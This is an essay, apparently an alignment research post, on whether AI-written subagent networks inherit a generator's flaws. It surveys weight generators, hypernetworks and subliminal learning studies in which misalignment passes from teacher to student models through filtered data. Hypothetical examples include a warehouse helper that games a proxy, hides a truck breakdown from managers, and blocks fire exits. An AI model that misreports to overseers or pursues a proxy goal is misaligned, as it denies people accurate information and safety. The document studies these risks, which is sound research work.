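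This is mildly good news for weight-writing. A generator that can write a new helper for every job doesn't need any one helper to be versatile, so $N$ can stay small. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting the tasks that systems train on to make mesa-optimizers less likely. But the generator has to handle all the variety that its helpers don't, so by the same reasoning it is more likely to be an optimizer. Some helpers would also still face a lot of variety, such as one that negotiates with suppliers.

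A network also needs enough capacity to run a search. Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimizers to be more likely in larger models and in models that can store intermediate results. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* suggests that a powerful search would be hard to fit into a single pass through a current network, but that one might form over many passes if the network can save information from one pass to the next. Its author is unsure about this, and nobody has established how much repetition a search needs. Still, a network as small as Astra's Breakout player has little capacity for one. A much better candidate is an adapter on a language model that takes many steps and reads its own earlier output. The generator wouldn't need to have written the search, because the base model might already contain one and the adapter might only give it a new target.

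Hypernetworks may add their own pressure towards subagents that search for solutions. Hubinger and colleagues observe that evolution selects DNA, which shapes a brain only indirectly, and that this favours compact designs. A general search method can be more compact than a long list of responses. Ordinary training selects a network's weights directly. With a hypernetwork, selection is indirect again, and the pressure for compactness may be especially strong in one like Fehr and Torr's, which builds every network from eight numbers. This is speculative, and Fehr and Torr's networks were far too small for it to matter.

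If a written network does search, it may still pursue a proxy for the generator's objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that pursuing something easy to measure takes less computation than working out how each action affects the real goal. Limiting how long the network can think should make internal search less likely, but if it searches anyway, the limit favors a crude objective. A generator could face this trade-off even when designing the network deliberately, because it delegated in order to get a smaller, faster network.

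A network that doesn't search can also be unsafe. *Selection vs Control* argues that a system can steer strongly towards an outcome without comparing options internally, as a plant does when it grows. Such a system could be badly misaligned, though according to the post it probably wouldn't plan to deceive anyone. The warehouse's purchasing helper, for example, could fill the aisles just by following a rule to buy whatever is heavily discounted.

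### Limiting what a subagent can do

Some commenters on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post thought that an agent could keep its parts under control without giving them perfect goals. Shah's objection, that a part can pursue a limited subgoal instead of a lasting goal, applies well to the routing helper. Writing the weights directly might make the limit more reliable, because the generator can leave out any way to store information between requests, so the limit doesn't depend on the helper restraining itself. The objection doesn't apply to the purchasing helper, which runs for months and whose orders affect its own later choices. It may or may not apply to Kwiatkowski's subagent, depending on how long that subagent runs.

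A commenter called nostalgebraist made a related point about the machine learning models he builds at work. He worries about mismatches between their training scores and his real goals, but he can usually put a bound on the trouble these cause. One of his models only chooses which items from a set to show to a user. He argued that even if a superhuman AI replaced it, not much could go wrong through such a narrow output.

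I would depend on what the output leads to.

A reporting helper that could only choose which of the day's warnings the managers see would have the same kind of output, and it could hide a truck breakdown. It also matters who sets the limit. In nostalgebraist's case, an engineer sets it from outside the model, but if the generator decides what its subagents can touch, the limit is only as trustworthy as the generator.

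David Manheim replied that the discussion assumes the agent can't pass its full objective to the subsystem, so the subsystem's goal is incomplete however intelligent it is. In another comment, he gave the example of a self-driving car that doesn't know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour injures or kills them. A subsystem whose only goal was accurate beliefs would have a reason to find out. When another commenter suggested learning from how companies manage their staff, Manheim answered that theories of delegation in business tend to assume that someone can turn the goal into a good metric, which is in doubt here.

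Manheim's point applies to any subagent that gets less than the full objective, including the routing helper, which blocked the fire exits because nothing in its task mentioned them. It doesn't apply to a full copy of the generator, but a copy is no smaller than the original. Manheim's point that a part will still have an incomplete goal also doesn't really refute Shah or nostalgebraist, who argued that such a part may be unable to do much harm. For brief jobs with harmless outputs, Shah and nostalgebraist seem to me to have the stronger argument.

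For a subagent that runs for months, places orders or talks to people, Manheim's is the stronger objection, because whatever the goal leaves out has time to affect the outcome.

### What perfect delegation would achieve

If a generator overcame all these difficulties and every subagent perfectly served the generator's objective $G$, subsystem alignment would be solved, since no part would work against the whole. But people would benefit only if $G$ matched the intended objective $U$.

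$G$ can differ from $U$ in two ways before the generator writes any weights, and better delegation from the AI to its helpers fixes neither. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the outer alignment problem, in which the training score fails to capture what the developers want, from the inner alignment problem, in which the trained system pursues something other than the score. The warehouse company had an outer alignment problem because it rewarded orders marked as shipped.

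A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose that each objective favours exactly one action on each day, and let $d(A,B)$ be the share of days on which objectives $A$ and $B$ favour different actions. For any subagent with objective $S_i$,

$$|d(G,U)-d(S_i,G)|\;\le\; d(S_i,U)\;\le\; d(G,U)+d(S_i,G)$$

If the trucks break down on 5% of days, and $G$ and $U$ disagree on only those days, then $d(G,U)$ is 0.05. A reporting helper that departs from $G$ on 1% of days will depart from $U$ on between 4% and 6% of them. If the AI delegates perfectly, the helper departs from $U$ on 5% of days, which are the days when the managers most need an accurate report. A less precise generator might by chance produce a helper that was more honest, or one that was worse under both objectives. Evidence that the helpers serve the AI faithfully would give the company a reason to trust them only if the company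 already had a reason to trust the AI.

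## By what routes can a generator's flaws reach the networks it writes?

Suppose the warehouse company discovers that its reporting helper counts printed labels as deliveries. Before the company can fix the helper, or decide which other helpers to distrust, it has to find out where the mistake came from. There are four likely explanations:

- Training rewarded the generator for the wrong thing, which shaped everything it writes.
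- The generator learned to write networks by imitating checkpoints that already made the mistake.
- The helper is an adapter, and the base model underneath it makes the mistake.
- Whoever asked for the helper gave the generator an instruction that was wrong or left something out.

None of these four routes requires the generator to have motives. A hypernetwork that only maps descriptions to weights can pass on a flaw through all four. A generator with its own goals might also pass on a flaw deliberately, but that is a separate question.

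The evidence here comes from present-day weight generators. Their known flaws are mostly wrong answers and unsafe replies, so the evidence shows how a flaw can pass from a generator to the networks it writes, but not whether an objective would pass in the same way.

### A toy example

Imagine a subagent that chooses between delivery plans by scoring each one on speed and safety. Its weights are the sum of a shared part $b$, which is the same in every subagent, and a task term $t$, which is specific to the job:

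$$\text{score} = (b_1+t_1)\times\text{speed} + (b_2+t_2)\times\text{safety}$$

Plan A scores 3 on speed and 1 on safety. Plan B scores 2 on speed and 3 on safety. A sound subagent weights speed and safety by $b=(1,1)$, while a flawed one uses $b=(1,0.2)$, which gives safety too little weight.

| Shared part $b$ | Task term $t$ | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | none | 4.0 | 5.0 | B |
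| (1, 0.2) | none | 3.2 | 2.6 | A |
| (1, 0.2) | (0.3, 0) | 4.1 | 3.2 | A |
| (1, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) | 3.4 | 3.2 | A |
| (1, 0.2) | (0, 0.5) | 3.7 | 4.1 | B |

The subagent chooses B whenever its total weight on safety is more than half its total weight on speed. Two of the task terms leave the flawed subagent below that threshold, though one of them adds some weight to safety. Only the task term (0, 0.5) makes it choose correctly.

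In that last case, the subagent still has the flaw, but its choice between A and B doesn't reveal it. Suppose a new plan C has a speed of 4 and a safety of 1. The subagent with total weights of (1, 0.7) scores C at 4.7 and B at 4.1, so it picks C. If the shared part were sound and the task term stayed the same, the total weights would be (1, 1.5), and B would win by 6.5 to 5.5. A company that had tested the subagent only on A and B would have found nothing wrong.

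The shared part could stand for a base model, habits that training left in the generator, or whatever a collection of checkpoints has in common. A bad instruction would instead change the task term. For example, adding a task term of (0, −0.8) to the sound shared part also gives (1, 0.2). The two subagents would be identical, so nobody could tell from the finished weights whether the shared part or the task term was at fault.

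In real networks, an adapter's weights add to the base model's, but the effects on behaviour don't simply add up, because the signal passes through many layers. A small adapter might therefore remove a flaw completely or make it much worse.

### A faulty training signal

Because a hypernetwork uses the same weights, $\phi$, for all its tasks, a fault in the training data for one task can affect the networks it writes for others.

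Take the hypernetwork that writes $w=\phi z$ for the task "multiply by $z$", where $\phi$ should be 1. Suppose the training answers for "multiply by 2" are correct, but those for "multiply by 5" are all 20% too high. If both tasks use the same inputs, the squared error is lowest when

$$\phi=\frac{2^2\times 1+5^2\times 1.2}{2^2+5^2}\approx 1.17$$

The hypernetwork now writes a weight of about 2.34 for "multiply by 2", although every example of that task was correct. A larger hypernetwork could learn to treat the two tasks differently, so the error wouldn't have to spread.

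*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic case, in which a hypernetwork writes safety filters for language models fine-tuned for particular jobs. Each filter is a small network that runs alongside a model and uses its internal states to decide whether to answer or refuse a prompt. The hypernetwork needs only the model's average internal states on about 50 prompts to write a filter.

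The researchers removed parts of the hypernetwork's training to see what each contributed. Without the part that tested the filters on harmless prompts, the hypernetwork wrote filters that refused too many such prompts, and accuracy fell substantially on every kind of task tested. Removing the instruction-following datasets substantially raised the harmful response rate for all the models held back for testing. Removing other categories of data had little effect.

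In both cases, one omission from training caused similar faults in several filters, including filters for models the hypernetwork had not been trained on. The filters misclassified prompts, but none acquired a new goal. Still, gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ according to the score, whether the score is wrong about facts or about what people want. If the warehouse company scored all its helpers against records that count labels as deliveries, the generator could learn to write that mistake into any helper that deals with shipments.

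### Copying flawed checkpoints

Han and colleagues describe diversity as an advantage of training generative models on checkpoints, and suggest that such a model could discover networks better than any it was trained on. However, it could also just reproduce those networks, including their flaws.

Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, tested four of these generators. They measured the Euclidean distance between each generated network's weights and those of the closest checkpoint in the training data. They also measured how far each checkpoint was from the nearest other checkpoint. If a generator wrote really new networks, these two distances should be about the same.

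The table gives average distances. They are comparable within a row but not between rows, since the networks have different designs.

| Generator | What its networks do | Generated network to nearest checkpoint | Checkpoint to nearest other checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | Recognize digits in house numbers | 8.11 | 50.0 |
| G.pt | Recognize handwritten digits | 2.25 | 3.64 |
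| HyperDiffusion | Represent 3D airplane shapes | 7.03 | 109.5 |
| P-diff | Classify photographs | 5.4 | 0.3 |

Of the networks HyperDiffusion generated, 94.4% were within a distance of 10 of some checkpoint, while no two checkpoints were within 50 of each other. When the researchers generated 20,000 networks and matched each to its closest checkpoint, all but 129 of the 2,749 checkpoints were matched at least once.

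Similar weights can still behave differently, so Zeng and colleagues also compared mistakes. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the sets of test images that two classifiers get wrong, their error overlap is

$$\frac{|I_1\cap I_2|}{|I_1\cup I_2|}$$

For instance, if each classifier gets 10 images wrong and 8 of these are the same, the overlap is 8 out of 12, or about 0.67. A generated network that overlaps heavily with one checkpoint has probably copied it. The researchers compared the generators with the cruder method of adding random noise to the checkpoints. At the same level of overlap, the noisy checkpoints were often at least as accurate as the networks from Hyper-Representations and G.pt. HyperDiffusion's networks represent 3D shapes, so the researchers compared the shapes instead and again found no advantage over adding noise.

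P-diff was the exception. Its networks were farther from the checkpoints than the checkpoints were from one another, beat the noisy checkpoints, and were more accurate than the originals. But P-diff had learned from 300 nearly identical checkpoints, saved at consecutive steps of a single training run. Its generated weights clustered around the average of these checkpoints, and averaging 16 randomly chosen checkpoints gave networks with similar accuracy and error overlap. Networks trained from scratch were 46.1 apart on average, compared with 6.3 between P-diff's networks and its checkpoints. So P-diff was interpolating, or blending checkpoints, within a very narrow range.

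These results suggest that such generators copy flaws along with abilities. Networks from Hyper-Representations gave the same answer as their closest checkpoint on 98.5% of test images, while the checkpoints averaged 51.3% accuracy, so the generated networks must have reproduced many wrong answers. Zeng and colleagues didn't plant a hidden flaw to see whether it would survive, but a generator that reproduces nearly all of a checkpoint's weights would probably also reproduce its untested behaviour.

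Blending, by contrast, might remove a rare flaw but would keep a common one. In the toy example, averaging equal numbers of sound and flawed subagents gives a subagent with weights (1, 0.6), which chooses the safer plan B. If three-quarters of them are flawed, the average is (1, 0.4), which chooses A. Averages of real networks are less predictable, though averaging models fine-tuned from the same base often improves accuracy.

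This evidence may not apply to hypernetworks trained on tasks, which Zeng and colleagues didn't test. These hypernetworks don't imitate checkpoints, so they have no particular network's mistakes to copy, and training discourages any mistake that lowers the score. The danger is that the score itself is faulty. Some hypernetworks fall in between. One version of Text-to-LoRA learned to reproduce existing adapters, and the hypernetwork that writes safety filters trained partly on how closely its filters matched a set of reference filters. Either could copy flaws from the networks it imitated.

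### Do newer generators still copy?

Zeng and colleagues tested only four methods and acknowledged that others might memorize less. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) responded to their concern about diversity by training on networks with separate random starting points, rather than on checkpoints from one run. This gives the generator more varied training data, but doesn't by itself show that the generator writes anything new.

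Another response uses the fact that a network's units can be reordered without changing what the network does. When Zeng and colleagues added reordered copies of the checkpoints to HyperDiffusion's training data, it stopped producing recognizable shapes. They suggested building generators whose design accounts for the reordering.

In *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) trained their generator on 10,000 separately trained networks that recognize handwritten digits, and on 50,000 that classify small photographs. To check for copying, they compared the accuracy, error overlap and weight similarity of the generated networks with those of the separately trained ones. On a combined score where 1 is a perfect match, their generator scored 0.91 for digits and 0.92 for photographs. No other method scored above 0.59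 for digits or 0.64 for photographs.

Accuracy alone would be misleading. The best competing method for digits produced networks that were 93.9% accurate, but their weights had an average similarity of 0.94 to the closest training network, so they were close to being copies. The new generator's networks were 94.4% accurate with a similarity of 0.55, about the same as between separately trained networks. Copying can therefore be avoided, at least for small networks. Piven and colleagues say that generating the weights of large general-purpose models this way remains an open challenge.

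But a generator that avoids copying can still reproduce mistakes that the whole collection shares. Networks trained on the same data tend to fail on some of the same images, and a generator can learn these failures as part of what such networks are like. The separately trained digit networks had an average error overlap of 0.56 with their closest match in the collection, and the generated networks had an overlap of 0.47.

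Piven and colleagues also trained a generator on networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Half of these networks were trained on data from California and half on data from Puerto Rico, where incomes are generally lower. When the request was for one of the two places, the generator wrote a network with the strengths and weaknesses typical of networks trained there. When the request was for something in between, it wrote single networks that did about as well across both places as a combination of one network from each. So a generator can pass on a limitation of the networks it learned from even when it isn't copying them, but the right request can reduce that limitation.

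In *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of generator to whole language models, though small ones. They trained 300 models with 51, 124 or 355 million weights on different mixtures of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. They then trained a generator to turn a description of the mixture into a full set of weights.

The researchers tested the generator on mixtures missing from its training, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On average, the generated models' perplexity differed by 4.1% to 5.1% from that of real models trained on the same mixtures. For the existing models with the most similar mixtures, the difference was 5.8% to 6.0%. This suggests that the generator does more than retrieve the nearest checkpoint, although the advantage is modest. The method compresses the weights before generating them, and the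 researchers had to fit the compression using all the models, including those they held back for the test.

The training data strongly affected the models' weights in this experiment. Among models trained repeatedly on the same few data mixtures, the mixture explained more than 85% of the variation in weights. All the models of a given size also shared the first 85% of their training. If that shared stage had introduced a flaw, every model the generator learned from could have had it, leaving the generator with no example of a model without it.

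### A flawed base model

A subagent made with an adapter keeps any flaw in its base model that the adapter doesn't correct. Fine-tuning can introduce such flaws even when the data is harmless. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on 22 ordinary datasets, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the models gave harmful responses to fewer than 5% of harmful prompts. Afterwards, the average rate was between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the test. In the worst case, a Llama model fine-tuned to follow general instructions gave harmful responses to 85.6% of the prompts in one test, up from 0.2%.

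If a company used one of these models as the base for all its helpers, each would start with the same weakness. There is no particular reason to expect a route-planning adapter to correct it, because the weakness wouldn't affect the route-planning score. This is an inference, since Aliev and colleagues didn't write task adapters for the weakened models.

Their hypernetwork shows that a generator can also counteract a flaw in the model it works with. On the 12 fine-tuned versions of each model held back for testing, the filters reduced harmful responses to below 1%. With the Llama models, the filters lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and on classifying news articles by 3.5 points.

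However, the filter doesn't change the fine-tuned model's weights, so the harmful responses return if someone removes the filter. It also checks the prompt before the model answers, so it might not help with a warehouse agent that receives a harmless request and does something harmful several steps later.

A flaw in the base model doesn't always count as inheritance. If a company pairs a sound hypernetwork with a flawed base model, the helpers have a flaw that their generator lacks, and the company should replace the base model. But if an AI writes adapters for copies of the model it runs on, the AI and its helpers share that model's flaws. SHINE comes close to this arrangement because its hypernetwork uses the language model's own weights.

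### A flawed instruction

Even a well-trained generator with a sound base model can write a bad subagent if the request is bad. The clearest evidence comes from a system that lets people switch individual safety rules on and off.

In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) built a hypernetwork that turns written safety policies into an adapter for a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in text before answering). The policies cover subjects such as violence, privacy and misinformation. The system converts each policy into a list of numbers, combines the lists, and writes the adapter from the result. An operator can mask a policy to leave it out of the combination. The reasoning model never receives the policies in its prompt, so they affect it only through the adapter.

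The researchers put different policies in the reasoning model's prompt and collected its responses to harmful requests. They then trained the hypernetwork to write adapters that reproduced each policy's responses without the policy in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of responses that a separate AI model judged safe.

| Adapter | Model with 1.5 billion weights | Model with 7 billion weights |
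|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| All policies on | 90.1% | 97.6% |
| Policy relevant to the request masked | 83.9% | 90.9% |

With every policy on, the adapters made both models considerably safer and did slightly better than putting the policies in the prompt. Masking the relevant policy removed part of the improvement. The same generator can therefore pass on more or less good behaviour, depending on its input.

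The comparison isn't exact because the masked figures come from a version of the hypernetwork that had only the first of two training stages, and the missing stage may account for some of the difference. The masked adapters were also still safer than the base model, possibly because the remaining policies cover some of the same requests as the masked one.

The generator also had to learn to withhold behaviour. When a policy was masked in the second stage of training, the researchers rewarded responses written without that policy over responses written with it. When a rule is missing, a generator without this training might leave it out, or it might fill the gap with whatever was usual in its training.

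Pathmanathan and Huang tested whether the effect extended to pairs of masked policies, which the hypernetwork had not been trained on. They used an AI judge to count the responses in which the model explicitly reasoned about each policy. When they masked the misinformation and privacy policies for the larger model, the count fell from 266 to 61 for misinformation and from 172 to 81 for privacy. The count for sexual content, which they had not masked, barely changed.

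Other combinations had more mixed results. Masking privacy and sexual content reduced the counts for both but raised the count for misinformation from 266 to 359. An instruction about one kind of behaviour can therefore change another kind that it doesn't cover.

Masking a policy also didn't always make the responses less safe. For categories such as violence, the model often kept refusing even when it reasoned less about the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this to the base model's earlier safety training. Here the base model made up for a gap in the subagent's instruction, but a flawed base model could also undermine a good instruction.

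In the warehouse, a manager might ask for a routing helper and forget to mention the fire exits. The helper would then have a flaw that the generator lacks, and the manager could fix it with a better request. But the AI might write the request itself. If it pursues printed labels, it could ask for a reporting helper that "counts completed shipments" and describe a completed shipment as one with a label. Its flaw would then pass to the helper through an ordinary instruction, even though the AI wasn't trying to reproduce its objective.

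### Tracing a flaw to its source

The company can test some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. It can run the base model without the adapter to see whether it already has the flaw, or rewrite the instruction and generate the helper again. If the generator learned from checkpoints, the company can look for one that makes the same mistakes. A faulty training signal is harder to confirm, because the company may have to correct the suspected fault and retrain the generator.

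These tests can mislead when the causes interact. In the toy example, a new instruction that changed the task term to (0, 0.5) would make the subagent choose the safer plan. The company might conclude that the old instruction was the problem and keep using the same shared part. The next subagent whose task term gave less weight to safety would choose plan A again.

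## Can a model pass on traits that nobody selected for?

A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a version in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their experiments, a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs acquired one of the teacher's traits, although the outputs didn't mention it. The evidence here comes from such experiments, none of which had one model write another's weights.

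### The number experiment

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the standard procedure. Researchers instruct a chatbot, the teacher, to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then train the student, which is the same chatbot without the instruction, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than it did before the training.

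In one control, a student trained on lists from a teacher with no special instruction didn't acquire the preference, so training on numbers alone isn't enough. Cloud and colleagues also paired teachers with students from different base models and generally found no transfer, which suggests that the lists don't contain a message that just any model could pick up. Other language models that examined the lists couldn't identify the trait either.

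The size of the effect varies a lot. When Nief and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 20.8% with a rank-8 adapter and to 50.4% with a rank-32 adapter. The original experiments used rank 8. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) got students based on Llama 3.1 8B to name the teacher's animal almost every time.

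Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way, through numbers, code or written reasoning. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) describe the misalignment in such studies as statistically significant but modest, and say it makes the student generally worse rather than giving it a particular aim. A later study, covered below, measured much larger effects with data closer to ordinary conversation.

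### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $d$. Let $J$ be the table of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. Because $d$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$.

The student trains to match those outputs, and its loss is half the squared difference. At the shared starting point, the slope of this loss is $-J^{\top}Jd$. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so with a small step size $\eta$ the student's weights change by

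$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top}Jd$$

To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, multiply it by $d$:

$$d^{\top}\Delta = \eta\, d^{\top}J^{\top}Jd = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

The overlap is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The student's first step therefore never moves it away from the teacher overall, whatever outputs it copies.

For example, suppose a network has two weights and the student copies the output $2w_1+w_2$, so $J=(2,1)$. If the teacher's change is $d=(0.3,-0.1)$, then $Jd=0.5$ and the student's step is proportional to $(1,0.5)$. The overlap is $0.3-0.05=0.25$, which is $0.5^2$. But the student's second weight went up while the teacher's went down. If the trait depended only on that weight, the student would have moved away from the trait. If the teacher's change had instead been $(0.1,-0.2)$, $Jd$ would be zero and the student would learn nothing.

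So the result needs one more assumption to apply to a trait. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) assume that the teacher's change was itself a single step of gradient descent on its own task. Then $d$ points in the direction that improves the teacher's task performance fastest, and any small step that overlaps with $d$ also improves the student's performance on that task, even if the student was never trained on it.

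The derivation also assumes that the two networks have the same layout and starting weights, that the teacher's weights haven't moved far from that start, and that the student takes one small step of plain gradient descent. It doesn't fit the number experiment exactly, because the teacher there usually gets its trait from an instruction, so its weights are the same as the student's starting weights and $d$ is zero. The derivation fits better when the teacher gets its trait by fine-tuning, and Cloud and colleagues found that the student picks up the trait in that case too.

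### From one step to a whole training run

The first step changes the student's weights and its sensitivities, so later steps might not keep moving it towards the teacher. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the student ends a full run with more of the trait if the pushes towards the trait add up to more than all the other influences on it. Experiments are needed to tell whether this condition is met in practice.

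*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested this on a small network with ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started with the same random weights but learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still recognized 55.3% of digits on average over 100 repetitions, compared with about 10% for guessing.

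At each step, the researchers compared the direction that made the student a better copy with the direction that made it better at digits. The two overlapped on 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. When the researchers removed the overlap from every step, the student copied the three outputs as well as before but recognized only 10.1% of digits. In this network, the small but persistent overlap therefore accounts for essentially all of the transfer.

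The push can also disappear. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, mostly studied simulated quantum networks, but they also ran comparisons with ordinary networks, which are more relevant here. They trained networks on pictures of digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student copied only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. The student picked up almost none of the confusion when both were a type of network commonly used for images. When both were a very narrow network of a simpler type, the student confused the two items about 41% as often as the teacher did, and wider versions passed on less. The teacher's weights had changed, but most of the change didn't affect its answers about digits, which is the $Jd=0$ case in practice. Zhang and Chen also found that moving the teacher further from the starting point helped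 transfer at first and then hurt it, as the small-change assumption broke down.

### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning in language models is a fragile side effect of training with LoRA adapters. They trained student models on numbers generated by Qwen and Gemma teachers, using adapters of many ranks as well as full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, grew as the rank rose, then shrank again, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning.

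Whether the students showed the trait also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One group trained with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Under that prompt, students in this group with rank-8 adapters named a wolf in 97.9% of answers. Under Qwen's usual prompt, they did so in 0.9%. A company that tested such a student only under Qwen's usual prompt would conclude that nothing had transferred.

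Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no transfer with full fine-tuning. Transfer also failed when they used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, a common variant that scales the step for each weight separately. They traced this failure to a few adapter weights whose very large gradients drowned out the signal.

Other researchers have since found transfer under both conditions. Morgulis and Hewitt gave the teacher its trait with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Across four models, the trait still reached students trained with full fine-tuning, and those trained with plain gradient descent after enough searching for good settings. They also cite Lawrence Feng's finding that transfer occurs at every LoRA rank if the learning rate and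 amount of data suit the rank. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) combined full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent and found transfer in a language model with 160 million weights.

These results rule out the claim that subliminal learning needs LoRA. Nief and colleagues' measurements may still be correct, because neither Morgulis and Hewitt nor Tang and colleagues used an instruction to give their teachers the trait, and their methods may have produced a stronger signal. LoRA seems to make the effect easier to get, and a null result under one set of training choices is probably weak evidence about what would happen under another.

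### What in the numbers carries the trait?

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between owls and certain numbers is a meaningless accident of a particular model's weights. They tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise made the effect 1.9 times as strong with Gemma and 1.3 times as strong with Llama. If meaningful associations carried the trait, noise should have weakened the effect.

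This shows that arbitrary quirks can pass on a trait when both models share them. It's weaker evidence that quirks fully explain how traits pass between normal models, because the noise created new quirks, and Hadley and Gultepe say that noise may not be the only cause.

Blank and colleagues explain the effect with steering vectors. They recorded a teacher's activations with and without its instruction and averaged the difference to get a vector. When they added this vector to a model without the instruction, the numbers it wrote passed on the trait. Removing the vector from a teacher that had the instruction nearly stopped the transfer. The student learned a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the trait. The researchers also tested preferences for 16 animals in Qwen. Steering couldn't make the model prefer four of them, and none of those four preferences transferred.

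According to Blank and colleagues, a vector that meaningfully changes answers about animals can also change lists of numbers in ways that have no meaning. A student from the same model that learns the vector to match the numbers also picks up the preference about animals. In a different model, the same preference would affect the numbers differently. This also helps with the case the derivation leaves out, by explaining how an instruction could act like a small change to the model.

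In both accounts, the connection between trait and numbers is specific to the model, but the accounts differ on what the student learns. Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitated a steering vector only when the teacher had been steered with one, not when it had been given an instruction. Both findings could be correct, because Hadley and Gultepe looked for a vector derived from asking a model about each animal, while Blank and colleagues looked for one derived from the instruction itself.

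In some models, simple number frequencies can account for much of the transfer. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer in their smaller models, the Pythia family, and 5% to 36% in OLMo models with about a billion weights. Earlier studies had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its lists removed most of the effect in larger chatbots, so the signal probably differs between models.

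### Do the models need a common starting point?

Li and colleagues found that transfer in a small digit-recognizing network occurred only when the teacher and student had the same initial weights. Hadley and Gultepe argue that this is also true of language models. Tang and colleagues tested this by varying whether the two models shared the same initial random weights, training text order, training text source, size and design. They had to train two of the models themselves because they discovered that published models meant to have different initial weights actually had the same ones.

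In each pairing, they trained many students with different settings and compared them with control students trained on numbers from a model without the trait. The table shows how many students beat every control and how much the probability of naming the animal rose in those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
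| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every row more often than chance would explain, so a common starting point isn't necessary, though it clearly helps. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that made the students worse at language in general. Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in small models.

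These results are consistent with the derivation, which shows that a common start is enough to push a student toward its teacher at first, but not that it is necessary. Hadley and Gultepe allow that models wouldn't need the same start if training on similar text gave them similar internal structure. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that such training sometimes does this, at least a little. This couldn't have happened in the digit networks, because their extra outputs were random and no training gave them a meaning.

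The preference passed between different models more readily when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, rather than only from the words the teacher chose. It transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. But this method can expose the student to the teacher's raised probability for the word "bear". In one pairing of models of different sizes, almost nothing transferred once the researchers left animal names out of the calculation.

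Some partly trained versions of a model were also good at passing on a preference to later versions but poor at picking one up. A generator that fails to influence a copy of itself could therefore still influence another model.

### Misalignment, and how to reverse it

A liking for owls is harmless, and it might not be a good guide to how misalignment spreads. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on one kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice. The students started as the original, well-behaved model and learned from the teacher in one of three ways:

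- In imitation, the student trained on the teacher's written responses.
- In full matching, it also learned the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word in those responses.
- In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own responses, and the teacher only supplied the probability of each word the student had chosen.

The requests were harmless and covered 29 subjects, and in the first two methods a filter removed any response that an AI judge rated as misaligned. In a second test, the requests were mathematics problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table gives the percentage of the students' later answers that were coherent but misaligned. The original model scored 6.7% and the teachers averaged 83.3%.

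| Method | Trained on varied requests | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Full matching | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On the varied requests, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than imitation did, even though the student's training included no text written by the teacher. In a separate test, filtering the student's own responses during training made no difference.

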